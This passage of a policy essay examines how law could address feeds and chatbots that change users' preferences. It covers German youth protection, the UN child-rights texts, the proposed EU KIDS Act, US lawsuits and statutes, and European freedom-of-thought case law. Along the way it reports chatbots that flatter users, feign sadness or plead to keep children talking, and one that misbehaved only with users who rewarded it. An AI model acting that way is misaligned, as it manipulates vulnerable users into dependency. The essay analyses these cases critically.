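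Reviewers also have to consider children who are more easily harmed than most, except in extreme cases. If they assessed only the risk to the average child, they would miss a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which misbehaved only with the few simulated users who rewarded it.

The goal is the weak point, because somebody has to decide what a socially capable person is like. In the 1950s the board put Tarzan comics on its list. The law now forbids it to list a work solely for its political, social, religious or philosophical content, which rules out the crudest abuses. Otherwise, its decisions depend on what the twelve members, and the society they come from, consider a good upbringing.

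Until a reform in 2021, reviewers judged products by their content. They can now also consider permanent features of a product, including mechanisms that resemble gambling or encourage excessive use. In 2023 the USK rated the football game *EA Sports FC 24* as suitable from age 12 because players could buy packs with random contents. Earlier games in the series had been open to all ages.

Feeds and chatbots still fit this procedure badly. Reviewers can play a football video game from start to finish, but two children with the same app see different videos, and a chatbot's reply doesn't exist until the child types something. Each of several hundred videos about a mental illness might deserve a rating of 6, but watching them all in two weeks could change a child's idea of who she is. German authorities also have little direct control over a service like TikTok, whose European base is in Ireland,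 because EU law makes Irish authorities and the European Commission mainly responsible for supervising it.

### What children's rights add

The German test is about preventing harm, so a feed that merely wastes a child's time will usually pass. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, sets a more ambitious goal. Under Article 29(1)(a), states agree that education should develop "the child's personality, talents and mental and physical abilities" to their fullest potential. Article 29(1) also calls for education to develop respect for human rights and for the child's parents, and to prepare the child for a responsible life in a free society.

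Article 29 is about education, but in 2001 the UN committee that oversees the Convention interpreted the word to include life experiences well beyond school. A chatbot that a child talks to every evening could plausibly count. A feed that narrowed a curious child's interests to a single topic would do badly against the goal of developing her fullest potential, even if it caused her no harm. But no company can measure that potential, and most schools would fail if held strictly to the same goal.

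The committee's General Comment 25 (2021), on children's rights in the digital environment, asks states to define and prohibit practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought, such as using software to infer their emotions. States should also ensure that automated systems "are not used to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions", or to limit their opportunities or development.

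Taken literally, this would prohibit a reading app that praises a child for finishing a chapter, and a chatbot that calms her down before an exam. The committee is unlikely to have meant that, since the same document welcomes digital education. It makes more sense to read this together with Article 29, as an objection to influence that serves someone else's purposes at the expense of the child's development. But then someone has to decide what an app is for, which is difficult when, for example, a language-learning app's nagging reminders serve both the child's education and the company's usage figures.

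General comments guide states in interpreting the Convention, but they are not binding law. The Convention places duties on states, so a child or her parents would normally need a national or European law to act against a company.

### The EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed such a law on 17 September 2026. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is meant to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems, and to replace differing national age limits with a single one. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that children under 13 generally could not have their own accounts on social media or video-sharing platforms. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a limited "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, and from 15 they could open accounts themselves.

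Article 9 of the proposal would also prohibit companies from designing or operating these platforms in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and features that penalize users who don't return regularly. The word "likely" means the article could cover even the short-sighted feed that changed its user without any incentive to do so, at least if she also used it excessively. If she acquired the new taste while watching for half an hour a day, Article 9 would probably not apply.

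*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) sets out the main duties in Article 14, which covers chatbots. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, their chatbots could not use what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Companies would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards. A chatbot that is part of a social network or game could not switch on automatically or appear prominently.

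These duties apply to "general conversational chatbots" as well as AI companions, provided minors can use them. That is sensible, because children also confide in chatbots that aren't sold as companions. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. In that age group, 40% used a general-purpose chatbot at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%.

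Those figures also matter because the proposal sets no minimum age for chatbots and instead requires tools that let parents allow and control access for children under 13. Parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot will not control that use well, and only 32% of those surveyed felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use of AI. The European Parliament had asked for a stricter rule. *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* describes its call for a minimum age of 16 that would also cover AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

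The proposed EU Kids Act targets design choices that can turn chatbot companionship into dependency, but Roeingh points out that it leaves companionship itself legal. That is narrower than the description given by Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, who said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

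None of this is law yet. The European Commission set a deadline of 26 November 2026 for public comments (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*) and will summarize them for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Ministers discussed the proposal on 20 November. *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports broad support for safe design but serious disagreement about age limits. Estonia opposes the limits because children will get around them and because some children find support only online. Austria fears that mini accounts would shift responsibility from platforms to parents, and the Netherlands notes that not every child has a parent who can supervise one. Germany likes the graduated approach but has doubts about requiring proof of parental custody.

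### Testing for harm that builds up slowly

To obey Article 14, a company would have to predict which designs create dependency. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, promises always to be there and encourages her to come back when she feels misunderstood. A reviewer might find any one of these messages kind, but after some months the child may be turning to the chatbot instead of to people.

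The proposal doesn't define where attachment ends and dependency begins. Some signs are fairly clear, such as a chatbot that acts upset when the child leaves or presents itself as irreplaceable. Comforting a lonely teenager is harder to classify, because it is also one of the useful things a companion chatbot can do. A ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old may also react quite differently to the same design.

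Attachment grew with daily use in the four-week trial of a warmer assistant, so short tests would miss much of the effect. A US Senate bill published on GovInfo includes the finding that extended conversations degrade chatbots' safeguards, a problem that tests of isolated replies would also miss.

The trial also gives some idea of how large a proper test would have to be. Its warmer versions led one additional person in 23 to want the assistant more while liking it less, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Suppose 21% of children show the pattern with the colder version and 25.3% with the warmer one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs roughly

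n = 7.84 × (0.21 × 0.79 + 0.253 × 0.747) / 0.043² ≈ 1,500 children in each group

The constant 7.84 follows from those two standards. A large company could recruit 3,000 children for a month, but keeping them for a year would be much harder. It would also have to give half of them a version it suspects of making children dependent, which few parents or ethics committees would allow. Simulated children avoid the ethical problem, but someone would first have to show that they become attached the way real children do.

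Protection therefore depends largely on monitoring after release, which has its own weaknesses. In the French survey, 50% of regular users of AI companions had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all teenagers surveyed, but Galissaire notes that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. A company could address this by giving a new feature to randomly chosen users first and comparing them over time with users who don't yet have it. But the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring, even though a small company can have a very popular companion app.

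Outsiders can't easily check the results. Researchers can learn something about a social media feed by recording what it shows, as The Washington Post did with TikTok. But Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, also objects that existing rules on AI testing mostly let companies choose their own methods and decide what counts as harmful. Whitford (2026), in *Tailored design, privacy rules drive latest US chatbot bill*, describes a US House bill that would make developers regularly assess whether their products foster emotional dependence. This requirement has the same drawback if developers also define dependence.

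The ban on reusing earlier conversations is much easier to check, because an inspector can tell a chatbot something one day and see whether it uses it the next. But the ban may not address the main cause, since memory mattered much less than warmth in the four-week trial. Memory can also protect a child, since a chatbot that can't draw on yesterday's talk of suicide may miss the warning in today's conversation. The proposal's safety exception is meant for such cases, but to use it, a company has to keep the information.

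Roeingh notices another gap. Article 14 doesn't expressly mention training, although agreeable, human-sounding replies often come from how developers train a model. A company might remove every instruction for its chatbot to be a friend and find that the chatbot still behaves like one, because users had rewarded that behavior.

### The American lawsuits and statutes

The United States has no general test like Germany's, and the Supreme Court has made it hard to introduce one. In 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, in part because the studies behind the ban showed correlation, not causation. German judges had let the legislature act despite such uncertainty. American families have therefore mostly argued that a chatbot is a badly designed product.

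The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters. She claimed that the company had designed the product defectively, partly by making its characters seem like real people to children. She also claimed that the company had been negligent, had failed to warn users, and had broken Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices.

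In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that those words were speech. The case never reached a verdict. Legis1, which covers the US Congress, reports that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the lawsuits brought by several families. By then Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s.

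The case settled without a ruling on which design features are defective. Even a verdict would have been of limited use as a standard for preference change, because Garcia's claim rested on a death and the court would have asked whether the design caused it. Product liability law does not readily recognize a child's gradual loss of interest in her friends as an injury.

States have since also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections"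 and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The central question in these suits is whether the company misled people about its product, which a court can decide without a theory of how a child's personality ought to develop.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people coming back. Legislators removed that restriction, which was the part of the bill most directly concerned with what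 users come to want.

The reminders may achieve little, since knowing that the adviser was an AI did not protect people in the sycophancy experiments. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF, a technology think tank that opposes broad restrictions, also considers warning labels and disclosures mostly ineffective. Yet disclosure is among the most common requirements in this field. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) identify it as a recurring theme, along with safeguards for minors, crisis procedures and bans on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. Nine of the twelve laws do not take effect until 2027.

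New York went much further on 28 October 2026, when its governor signed a law that restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18. The categories include simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided the day before (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when a young user turns away from them, so that the child feels guilty and keeps talking.

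Banning specific features solves much of the testing problem. An inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot and see whether it pleads, instead of waiting a year to find out whether a child has become dependent. A developer can run the same check before release. But such a ban will also stop some harmless or useful behaviour. A ban on offering opinions would stop a chatbot from telling a teenager his essay is dull, and a ban on simulating emotion would stop it from saying it was glad to hear about his exam. A list of banned features can also miss a design that creates dependency in a way nobody anticipated.

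### Whether the rules could extend to adults

In practice, many of these rules will also apply to adults. The duties in the KIDS Act apply unless a company has established that the user is over 18. New York's law treats users as minors until there is evidence that they are adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a further California law that makes operators either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Adults who would rather not prove their age get the child's version, though they can usually leave it by proving their age.

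Adults may need more protection than this. The people who became attached to the warmer assistant were adults, as were those who grew more convinced that they were right in a quarrel. Children are still developing critical thinking and self-control, as ITIF says, but these abilities grow gradually and vary between people, so a lonely 40-year-old may be no better at resisting a pleading chatbot than a confident 16-year-old.

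Even so, legislators could not extend the German test to adults just by deleting the word "children". The test judges media by whether they help or hinder someone in becoming a responsible and socially capable person. Parents and the state can hold that goal for a child because she can't yet choose her own. The philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote of a child's right to an open future, meaning that others should keep her options available until she can decide between them. Once she is an adult, she can decide for herself, and may choose to close off some of those options.

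The charge of paternalism is more serious against a development test for adults than against most safety laws. A seat-belt law overrides a driver's choice, but nearly all drivers want to survive, so the law serves a goal they already have. Under a development test, officials would judge what people want out of life. If a man preferred evenings with a chatbot to evenings with friends, a regulator would have to decide whether his personality had developed badly.

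Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected something similar in 1967, a welfare law that allowed courts to place adults in institutions if they were leading disorderly lives and lacked the strength to change. The judges held that it is not the state's task to improve its citizens, so it may not lock them up for that purpose alone when they are no danger to themselves or others. A rule about chatbots would interfere far less than confinement does, but the court's reasoning about the role of the state would still count against any law meant to give adults better preferences.

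This objection applies less to rules about a chatbot's methods. A ban on chatbots that feign distress to keep users from leaving doesn't require lawmakers to decide how people should spend their evenings. EU rules against manipulative and addictive design already give adult consumers some protection of this kind. Other restrictions designed for children would greatly burden adults. The ban on memory, for example, would make an assistant nearly useless for a project lasting several weeks. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions*, ITIF argues that the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would keep under-18s away from AI companions, tramples on free speech and cuts parents out. The free-speech objection would be even stronger if such a law covered adults, who have no parents to decide for them.

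Regulators could instead let adults set the goal. The French survey asked young people whether they spent more time than they would like with each kind of AI tool. Among users of AI companions, 59% said yes, compared with 45% of users of general-purpose chatbots. Galissaire warns against treating this as a measure of addiction, but it is a reasonable measure of conflict between what people do and what they want to do. A regulator could ask adults the same question and require changes to a product if too many of its users said yes, without deciding for anyone how much time is too much. This approach would miss users whom the product had changed so much that they no longer minded the time they spent on it.

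## Freedom of thought and the line between persuasion and improper pressure

Regulators can avoid deciding what adults ought to want by looking at how someone tries to change an adult's mind. The European Court of Human Rights has had to do this in disputes over religious conversion, where it hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 9 of the Convention protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change one's religion. A new faith can change how a person wants to live and what she wants for her children, so these cases concern preferences at least as deep as any that a feed or chatbot is likely to affect.

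### A visit by Jehovah's Witnesses

In March 1986 Minos Kokkinakis and his wife visited a woman named Kyriakaki in Sitia, Crete. He was a retired businessman and a Jehovah's Witness, and Greek police had arrested him more than sixty times. The couple talked to her for ten or fifteen minutes, partly about pacifism, and read to her from a religious book. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, told the police.

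Greek law made it a crime to try to undermine the beliefs of someone of another faith by offering inducements, using fraud, or taking advantage of their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". An appeal court sentenced Kokkinakis to three months in prison, which it converted into a fine. It reasoned that he had interpreted Scripture so skilfully that Kyriakaki, who knew little doctrine, could not answer him. She had testified that the conversation did not influence her beliefs.

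In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion. The judges wrote that this freedom includes the right to try to convince others, because without that right the freedom to change religion would likely have no practical effect.

The Strasbourg judges then distinguished bearing Christian witness, which the Convention protects, from improper proselytism, which it does not. They declined to define improper proselytism in the abstract, but gave some examples from a 1956 report for the World Council of Churches, which included offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and using violence or brainwashing. More generally, they described it as incompatible with respect for other people's freedom of thought. The Greek courts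 had repeated the words of the statute without showing that Kokkinakis had used any improper means.

The ruling implies that arguing skilfully with someone who cannot rebut the argument is not improper in itself. This matters for AI because an assistant knows more than most of its users about most subjects. If that gap in knowledge were enough to make an argument improper, an assistant could hardly explain anything controversial.

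The judges disagreed about what had happened in those fifteen minutes. Judge Valticos saw an experienced salesman of religion and "a naïve woman", and thought Article 9 does not protect persistent attempts to change another person's faith. Judges Foighel and Loizou wrote that teaching requires openness, and that the couple had entered the house on a false pretext. Kyriakaki had said she would not have let them in if they had told her they were Jehovah's Witnesses. Judge Martens thought the pretext was at worst a trivial lie.

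Martens also rejected the idea of improper proselytism. He argued that because the state must be neutral between religions, it has no standard for deciding which methods of conversion are proper, and it should assume that adults can decide for themselves. He doubted that anyone could say where insistent teaching turns into something like brainwashing. He mentioned a 1984 study for the Dutch parliament that found no evidence that new sects in the Netherlands used such methods.

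His argument about neutrality applies only partly to AI. A state has less of a duty to be neutral about how companies keep customers than about how churches win converts. But a regulator who decided which tastes or attachments were good for adults would face much the same objection.

### Officers, airmen and civilians

In a later case, Greek courts convicted three air force officers for preaching to airmen of lower rank, and two of them also for preaching to civilians. The officers belonged to the Pentecostal Church, which expects all believers to spread their faith. In *Case of Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the convictions concerning the airmen but not those concerning the civilians.

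One airman testified that he felt obliged to take part in religious discussions because the officers outranked him. Another counted about 80 conversations with two of the officers. He called them very good officers who were always polite, but said that their approaches bothered him. The judges found no threats or inducements. They explained that a subordinate may find it hard to rebuff a superior or leave a conversation, so an exchange that would be harmless between civilians can become harassment in the armed forces, even if the officers do not consciously apply pressure. Not every discussion of religion between ranks would be harassment, however. The suspension of the penalties also helped the government's case.

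The civilians included a family whose relative had been raging at his wife and saying he saw Satan in her. One officer calmed him down and then preached to the family and some neighbours. The judges found no evidence that any of them felt obliged to listen.

Anastassia Zounara's case was harder. Over about five months, while her marriage was breaking down, two of the officers urged her to join their church and told her that the devil possessed her and her children. She developed psychological problems and eventually cut off contact. The judges noted that she had sought the officers out herself. They did not think her distress was severe enough to require special protection, and they took her decision to cut off contact as a sign that the officers had not put improper pressure on her.

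This last inference is weak. Her departure shows that she could eventually leave, not that she was free to do so during the previous months. Almost any app would pass such a test, because users can delete it in seconds. Someone who has become attached to a companion chatbot can delete it just as quickly, but may find the decision much harder than other users would.

The point about unconscious pressure is more useful, because a court need not find that anyone intended to manipulate a user. But the airmen could testify about pressure because they had noticed it, whereas people whose tastes shift while they scroll usually feel none. Valticos, who would have upheld every conviction, wrote that brainwashing can happen "by flooding or drop by drop". A feed might well work drop by drop, but he treated every deliberate attempt to convert someone as improper, which would also cover honest argument.

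A third airman, Nikolaos Kafkas, had converted. He testified that he had started the conversations himself and that nobody had pressured him. His father said that the officers had exploited their rank and promised his son leave if he visited their church. The Greek courts sided with the father. Most of the Strasbourg judges deferred to them and concluded that Kafkas must have felt constrained to some extent.

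Judge van Dijk dissented on this point. He accepted that courts may presume undue influence when an officer converts a subordinate, but thought that evidence should be able to rebut it. He also objected that the courts had preferred hearsay from the convert's father, who was presumably unhappy about the conversion, to the convert's own testimony.

The same problem arises when a user says she is happy with the way an AI system has changed her. If a court always accepts her word, the most effective influence will be the safest from challenge, but if it never does, nobody can show that she changed her mind freely. Van Dijk's rebuttable presumption seems a sensible compromise, especially because it directs the court to facts such as who started the conversations. Later persuasion cannot change those facts, although it may change how people remember them.

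Judge Repik instead objected that neither Greek statutes nor Greek case law distinguished between preaching to airmen and preaching to civilians, so the officers could not have known in advance that only preaching to airmen could lawfully lead to punishment. A designer would be in the same position if they had to rely on judges to identify the relevant power difference afterwards.

### What schools may teach

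Schools are more like recommender systems than preachers are, because schools select what large numbers of people see over several years. Schools also try to shape their pupils' values, and people generally don't expect them to stop.

In 1970 Denmark made sex education compulsory in state schools. Some Christian parents objected, relying on a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights that requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education. In the Kjeldsen case in 1976, the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint by six votes to one. It reasoned that most school subjects touch on philosophical questions, so schools could hardly function if parents could veto everything that did. But it also held that the state must convey information in "an objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and may not aim to indoctrinate pupils.

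The Danish lessons had moral aims, since the government wanted to warn children about unwanted consequences of sex, including abortions and venereal disease. The judges considered these aims general enough for a democratic state to pursue, and found that the lessons did not advocate a particular kind of sexual behaviour. Parents could still advise their children at home or send them to subsidised private schools.

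Norway lost a similar case, Folgerø, in 2007 by nine votes to eight. It had combined Christianity, other religions and philosophy into one compulsory subject, and several non-Christian parents wanted their children fully exempted. Given Norway's history, the judges accepted that Christianity could take up about half of the syllabus, but they objected that it was also treated differently in kind. The law called for thorough knowledge of Christianity but not of other religions, and it started from the aim of helping to give pupils a Christian upbringing, with their parents' agreement. Pupils could also end up saying prayers or learning religious texts by heart.

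Norway allowed partial exemptions, but the judges found them inadequate. Parents had to know the lesson plans in advance to identify what they objected to. They often had to give reasons, which might reveal their beliefs. The school could then have the child watch an activity instead of joining in. A platform's "not interested" button has some of the same faults. The user has to notice what the feed is doing and identify what she dislikes, and each time she presses the button she tells the company more about herself.

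This standard is practical because courts can apply it without finding out whether any pupil's beliefs have changed. The judges in both cases examined statutes, official guidance and syllabuses. They also assessed the course as a whole, so material that was harmless in one lesson could still count as part of a pattern. An auditor could assess a month of recommendations in a similar way.

It is harder to say what the auditor should look for. A feed adapts to its user, and few people who like cats want to see just as much about dogs. The Strasbourg judges also use "convictions" only for serious and coherent views about important matters, so most tastes would not qualify. Mawhinney (2025), in *Compulsory curricula and human rights*, criticises courts' reliance on the standard even in education, and describes the core purpose of the parents' right as preventing the state from monopolising education.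 That purpose may transfer to AI better than the standard does. A regulator guided by it would ask whether one company's system supplies most of what a person hears about a subject, rather than whether every feed is balanced.

### What decided the cases

The outcomes depended mainly on the means of influence, the difference in power, the person's vulnerability, and whether she could leave or hear other views.

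| Person influenced | Means and power | Vulnerability | Alternatives | Did beliefs change? | Improper influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyriakaki | One short talk with a visitor | Knew little doctrine | Could end the visit | No | Not shown |
| Two airmen | Repeated talks with superiors | Subordinate rank | Hard to walk away | No sign of it | Yes |
| Kafkas | Talks with superiors, which he said he began | Subordinate rank | Hard to walk away | Yes | Yes |
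| Zounara | Repeated urging and talk of demons | Marriage breaking down | Eventually broke off contact | She left the church | Not shown |
| Danish pupils | Compulsory lessons with general moral aims | Children | Parents, private schools | Not examined | No |
| Norwegian pupils | Compulsory lessons with a Christian emphasis | Children | Exemptions that were hard to use | Not examined | Yes |

Whether beliefs changed made little difference. The officers put improper pressure on airmen who apparently kept their faith, and Kokkinakis would probably have won even if Kyriakaki had become a Jehovah's Witness the next day. The judges therefore did not need a baseline, which is convenient for courts and regulators.

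The disadvantage of judging influence only by its means is that a large change produced by gentle means goes unchecked. Someone who spent two years with a pleasant, honest assistant that she could easily delete would have no grounds for complaint under these cases, however much she had changed. The judges also did not say how much weight each factor should carry. Zounara was more distressed than the airmen, but the airmen's rank mattered more than her distress, and it is unclear how a court would compare either with a teenager's attachment to a chatbot.

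### The inner sphere

In both Greek conversion cases, the people who complained to Strasbourg were those who had tried to convert others. The judges asked whether Greece was entitled to punish them, and considered the listeners' freedom only as a reason to limit the speakers' freedom. A user who complains about a feed is in the listener's position, so she needs a right of her own.

Human rights lawyers look for absolute protection in the *forum internum*, the inner sphere of thought and belief. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state limit how people manifest a religion, for example to protect public safety or the rights of others, but not their freedom to hold or change a belief. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights draws the same line, and its protection of thought applies even in a national emergency. Courts can weigh the German right of personality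 against other interests, but an absolute right does not give way to them once a court has found an interference.

Ahmed Shaheed's *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief* (2021) was the first attempt within the UN to explain comprehensively what freedom of thought covers. Shaheed, then the UN's independent expert on religious freedom, found that more than 100 national constitutions recognise the right but that international bodies have hardly ever applied it, usually deciding cases on other grounds. Eight governments agreed in the *Nordic-Baltic Statement on freedom of religion and belief* (2021) that the right's scope remains poorly understood, particularly where it meets freedom of expression.

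Shaheed proposes that the right to freedom of thought has four attributes. People need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for what they think, and nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts. States should also provide an environment in which people can think freely, though some of the people he consulted feared that governments would use this duty as an excuse for propaganda.

The freedom not to reveal one's thoughts could already cause trouble for recommenders, which infer interests from what people watch. Some scholars regard search histories and similar records as part of a person's thinking, just as a notebook can serve as part of someone's memory. Shaheed is cautious about this idea because absolute protection for such records would create difficulties, for example in criminal cases, and the right to privacy already gives them qualified protection.

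For a change in preferences, impermissible alteration is the more important attribute, and scholars have proposed three forms of it. Coercion uses force or threats, or denies people things such as education, medical care or work. Modification changes the brain directly without free and informed consent, for instance with drugs or electrical stimulation. Manipulation works through a person's psychological processes but takes control of them. To identify manipulation, Shaheed suggests asking about four matters, among others:

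- Consent: whether the person agreed to the practice, freely and with enough information.
- Concealment: whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence.
- Power: whether the influencer is much more powerful and uses that power to promote one narrative at the expense of others, and whether the person can easily change or appeal this.
- Harm: whether the influence was meant to cause harm or did so. Some scholars require harm, while others regard it only as making a violation worse.

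The question about concealment works well for slanted writing suggestions, which most people in the experiment did not notice. It works less well for flattery, which swayed people whether they thought an AI or a human had written it. It also refers to intended influence, but a recommender can change its users without anyone intending it to. The judges in the air force officers' case handled this better by accepting that people can apply pressure unconsciously.

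Consent is even harder to use as a test. A user who opens an account agrees to see recommendations, but she rarely agrees to let them change her tastes. The company can't properly inform her of that risk, because it seldom knows how its feed will change her. Nearly every platform would pass a test that required only consent to the service, and none would pass if users had to consent to each likely change in their tastes.

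Shaheed expects the importance of each factor to vary from case to case. An imbalance of power might matter most when a company filters what children see, whereas finding that a parent had influenced a child impermissibly might require evidence of harm. This flexibility is reasonable, but it leaves designers without a threshold they can apply before releasing a system.

### Whether a preference is a thought

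International law does not define "thought". Shaheed reports that the legal scholar Nita Farahany limits the word to mental products with rich or substantive content, which excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences. On her definition, a system that makes people fond of short clips may not affect their freedom of thought, even if it uses unpleasant means. It might do so if it changed their political opinions.

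Other scholars reply that emotions are part of thinking, because they incline the mind towards some thoughts and away from others. Human rights treaties give this reply some support. They protect the freedom to adopt a religion, and it would be odd if that protection covered a believer's theology but not her desire to live by it, which is partly a preference.

That argument works best for deep preferences, such as a commitment to a faith or a political cause, which are much closer to convictions than a craving for one more video is. Courts would probably have to distinguish preferences by depth, as the German judges do when they limit the right of personality to matters of real importance. Freedom of thought might then protect users against a feed that changed their religion or politics, while leaving most changes of taste to consumer law.

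### Why an absolute right has to be narrow

If every influence on a person's thoughts counted as an interference unless she had expressly agreed to it, parents, novelists, advertisers and friends would all be interfering with her freedom of thought. Because the right is absolute, no good purpose could justify the interference, and the state might even have to stop them under its duty to protect the right. That would suppress freedom of expression. It would also harm freedom of thought, since people form their thoughts partly from what others tell them.

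Shaheed recounts that the drafters of the UN treaty agreed its ban on coercion in matters of belief should not cover moral or intellectual persuasion. Shaheed also treats ordinary social influence as permissible. But if the right to freedom of thought prohibited only threats, forced drugging and brain stimulation, it would cover almost nothing that recommenders and assistants do.

One reply is that an absolute right can have a threshold. The European Convention's ban on torture and inhuman treatment is absolute, but it covers only treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. Judges assess severity by considering all the circumstances, such as how long the treatment lasted and who the victim was. They could use Shaheed's questions in the same way to decide whether an influence amounts to manipulation. If it did, neither the company's profits nor its other users' enjoyment could justify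 it.

This makes the right workable, but courts still weigh interests, only earlier, when they set the threshold. A judge who valued a popular service could raise the threshold instead of openly holding that the service's benefits outweighed the interference. Ordinary proportionality analysis at least makes that choice more explicit.

### Two levels of protection

Another reply is to reserve the absolute right to freedom of thought for the worst cases and leave the others to rights that a state may limit. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, gathers criteria from work by the legal scholars Sjors Ligthart and Naomi van de Pol for deciding when an interference with the mind calls for absolute protection and when the qualified protection of privacy is enough.

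The criteria for distinguishing improper pressure from persuasion include how severe the mental effects are and what method caused them. Indoctrination or brainwashing counts for more than milder methods, and content such as religious belief, political opinion or sexual orientation counts for more than trivial matters. A court would also consider how much control the person retains over her thoughts, and whether the method undermined or bypassed that control. Children, elderly people, people with mental disabilities and prisoners are especially vulnerable, and differences in power also matter, including at work. A court would have to judge each case in its context.

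Remaining control is the most promising of these criteria for AI systems because it concerns the person's situation after the influence, rather than the life she would have led without it. Suppose a user decides she no longer wants to be so interested in a topic. A researcher could observe whether she manages to lose interest over the next few months, and whether the feed helps or hinders her. The French survey that asked young people whether they spent more time on AI tools than they would like gives some indication of lost control, although it measured time rather than thoughts.

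But someone who has wholly adopted a new preference may never try to give it up, so she could seem to have excellent control over it only because she doesn't want to change it. A court could ask whether she could reconsider if she wanted to, but evidence would be hard to get until she tried.

The criteria determine how strong the protection should be, not whether a particular influence is lawful. If a court decided that a feed's effect on a user's taste in films was too mild for absolute protection, it would still have to balance the user's privacy against the company's interests. Most effects of recommenders and assistants would probably also be too mild, so freedom of thought would add little to the law that already applies to them.

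ODIHR warns against treating the mind only as a private space that outsiders must not enter. Thinking is an activity that people do in contact with others and with information. This supports the case for education and access to varied sources, but it makes the boundary of the absolute right to freedom of thought harder to draw. A system that supplies information, answers objections and suggests conclusions may be taking part in a person's thinking as well as influencing it from outside.

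### A right to mental self-determination

Another reply is to recognise a separate right covering influences on the mind. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), the German legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue for a human right to mental self-determination and for making serious violations of it a crime. They ask how much control people have over the way an influence affects them.

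Bublitz and Merkel distinguish indirect interventions, such as words and images that a person perceives and processes, from direct interventions, which alter the workings of the mind itself. A person can usually examine and reject an argument she hears, but she has no comparable control over a drug someone put in her coffee. Bublitz and Merkel therefore regard direct interventions as generally illegitimate without consent, and indirect ones as generally permissible. This distinction explains why a speech and a pill that produce the same opinion can deserve different treatment, and it does not require judging whether the opinion is good.

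Recommendations and chatbot replies reach people through their eyes and ears, so they are presumed permissible unless there is reason to think otherwise. Shaheed cites Bublitz and Merkel's paper for the view that conscious, uncoerced processes such as persuasion are legitimate at first sight, though not always. Because this view refers to conscious processes, it leaves room to object to influences that people do not notice.

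Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, applies the right to mental self-determination to AI. He argues that existing rights let people keep information to themselves and hold or express a thought, but do not clearly protect them while they are forming one. Mental self-determination would protect their control over their own decision-making. He defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, especially in their fast, automatic thinking.

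Faraoni starts from an ordinary nudge, in which a cafeteria owner puts salad in front of dessert because people tend to take what is easy to reach. The owner has to choose one arrangement for all customers, but a website can give each visitor a different one and change it during the visit in response to what she does. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this a hypernudge. Over time, such a system can learn what works on each person, even if its designers do not understand why. Faraoni concludes that a right to mental self-determination should include a right not to be hypernudged.

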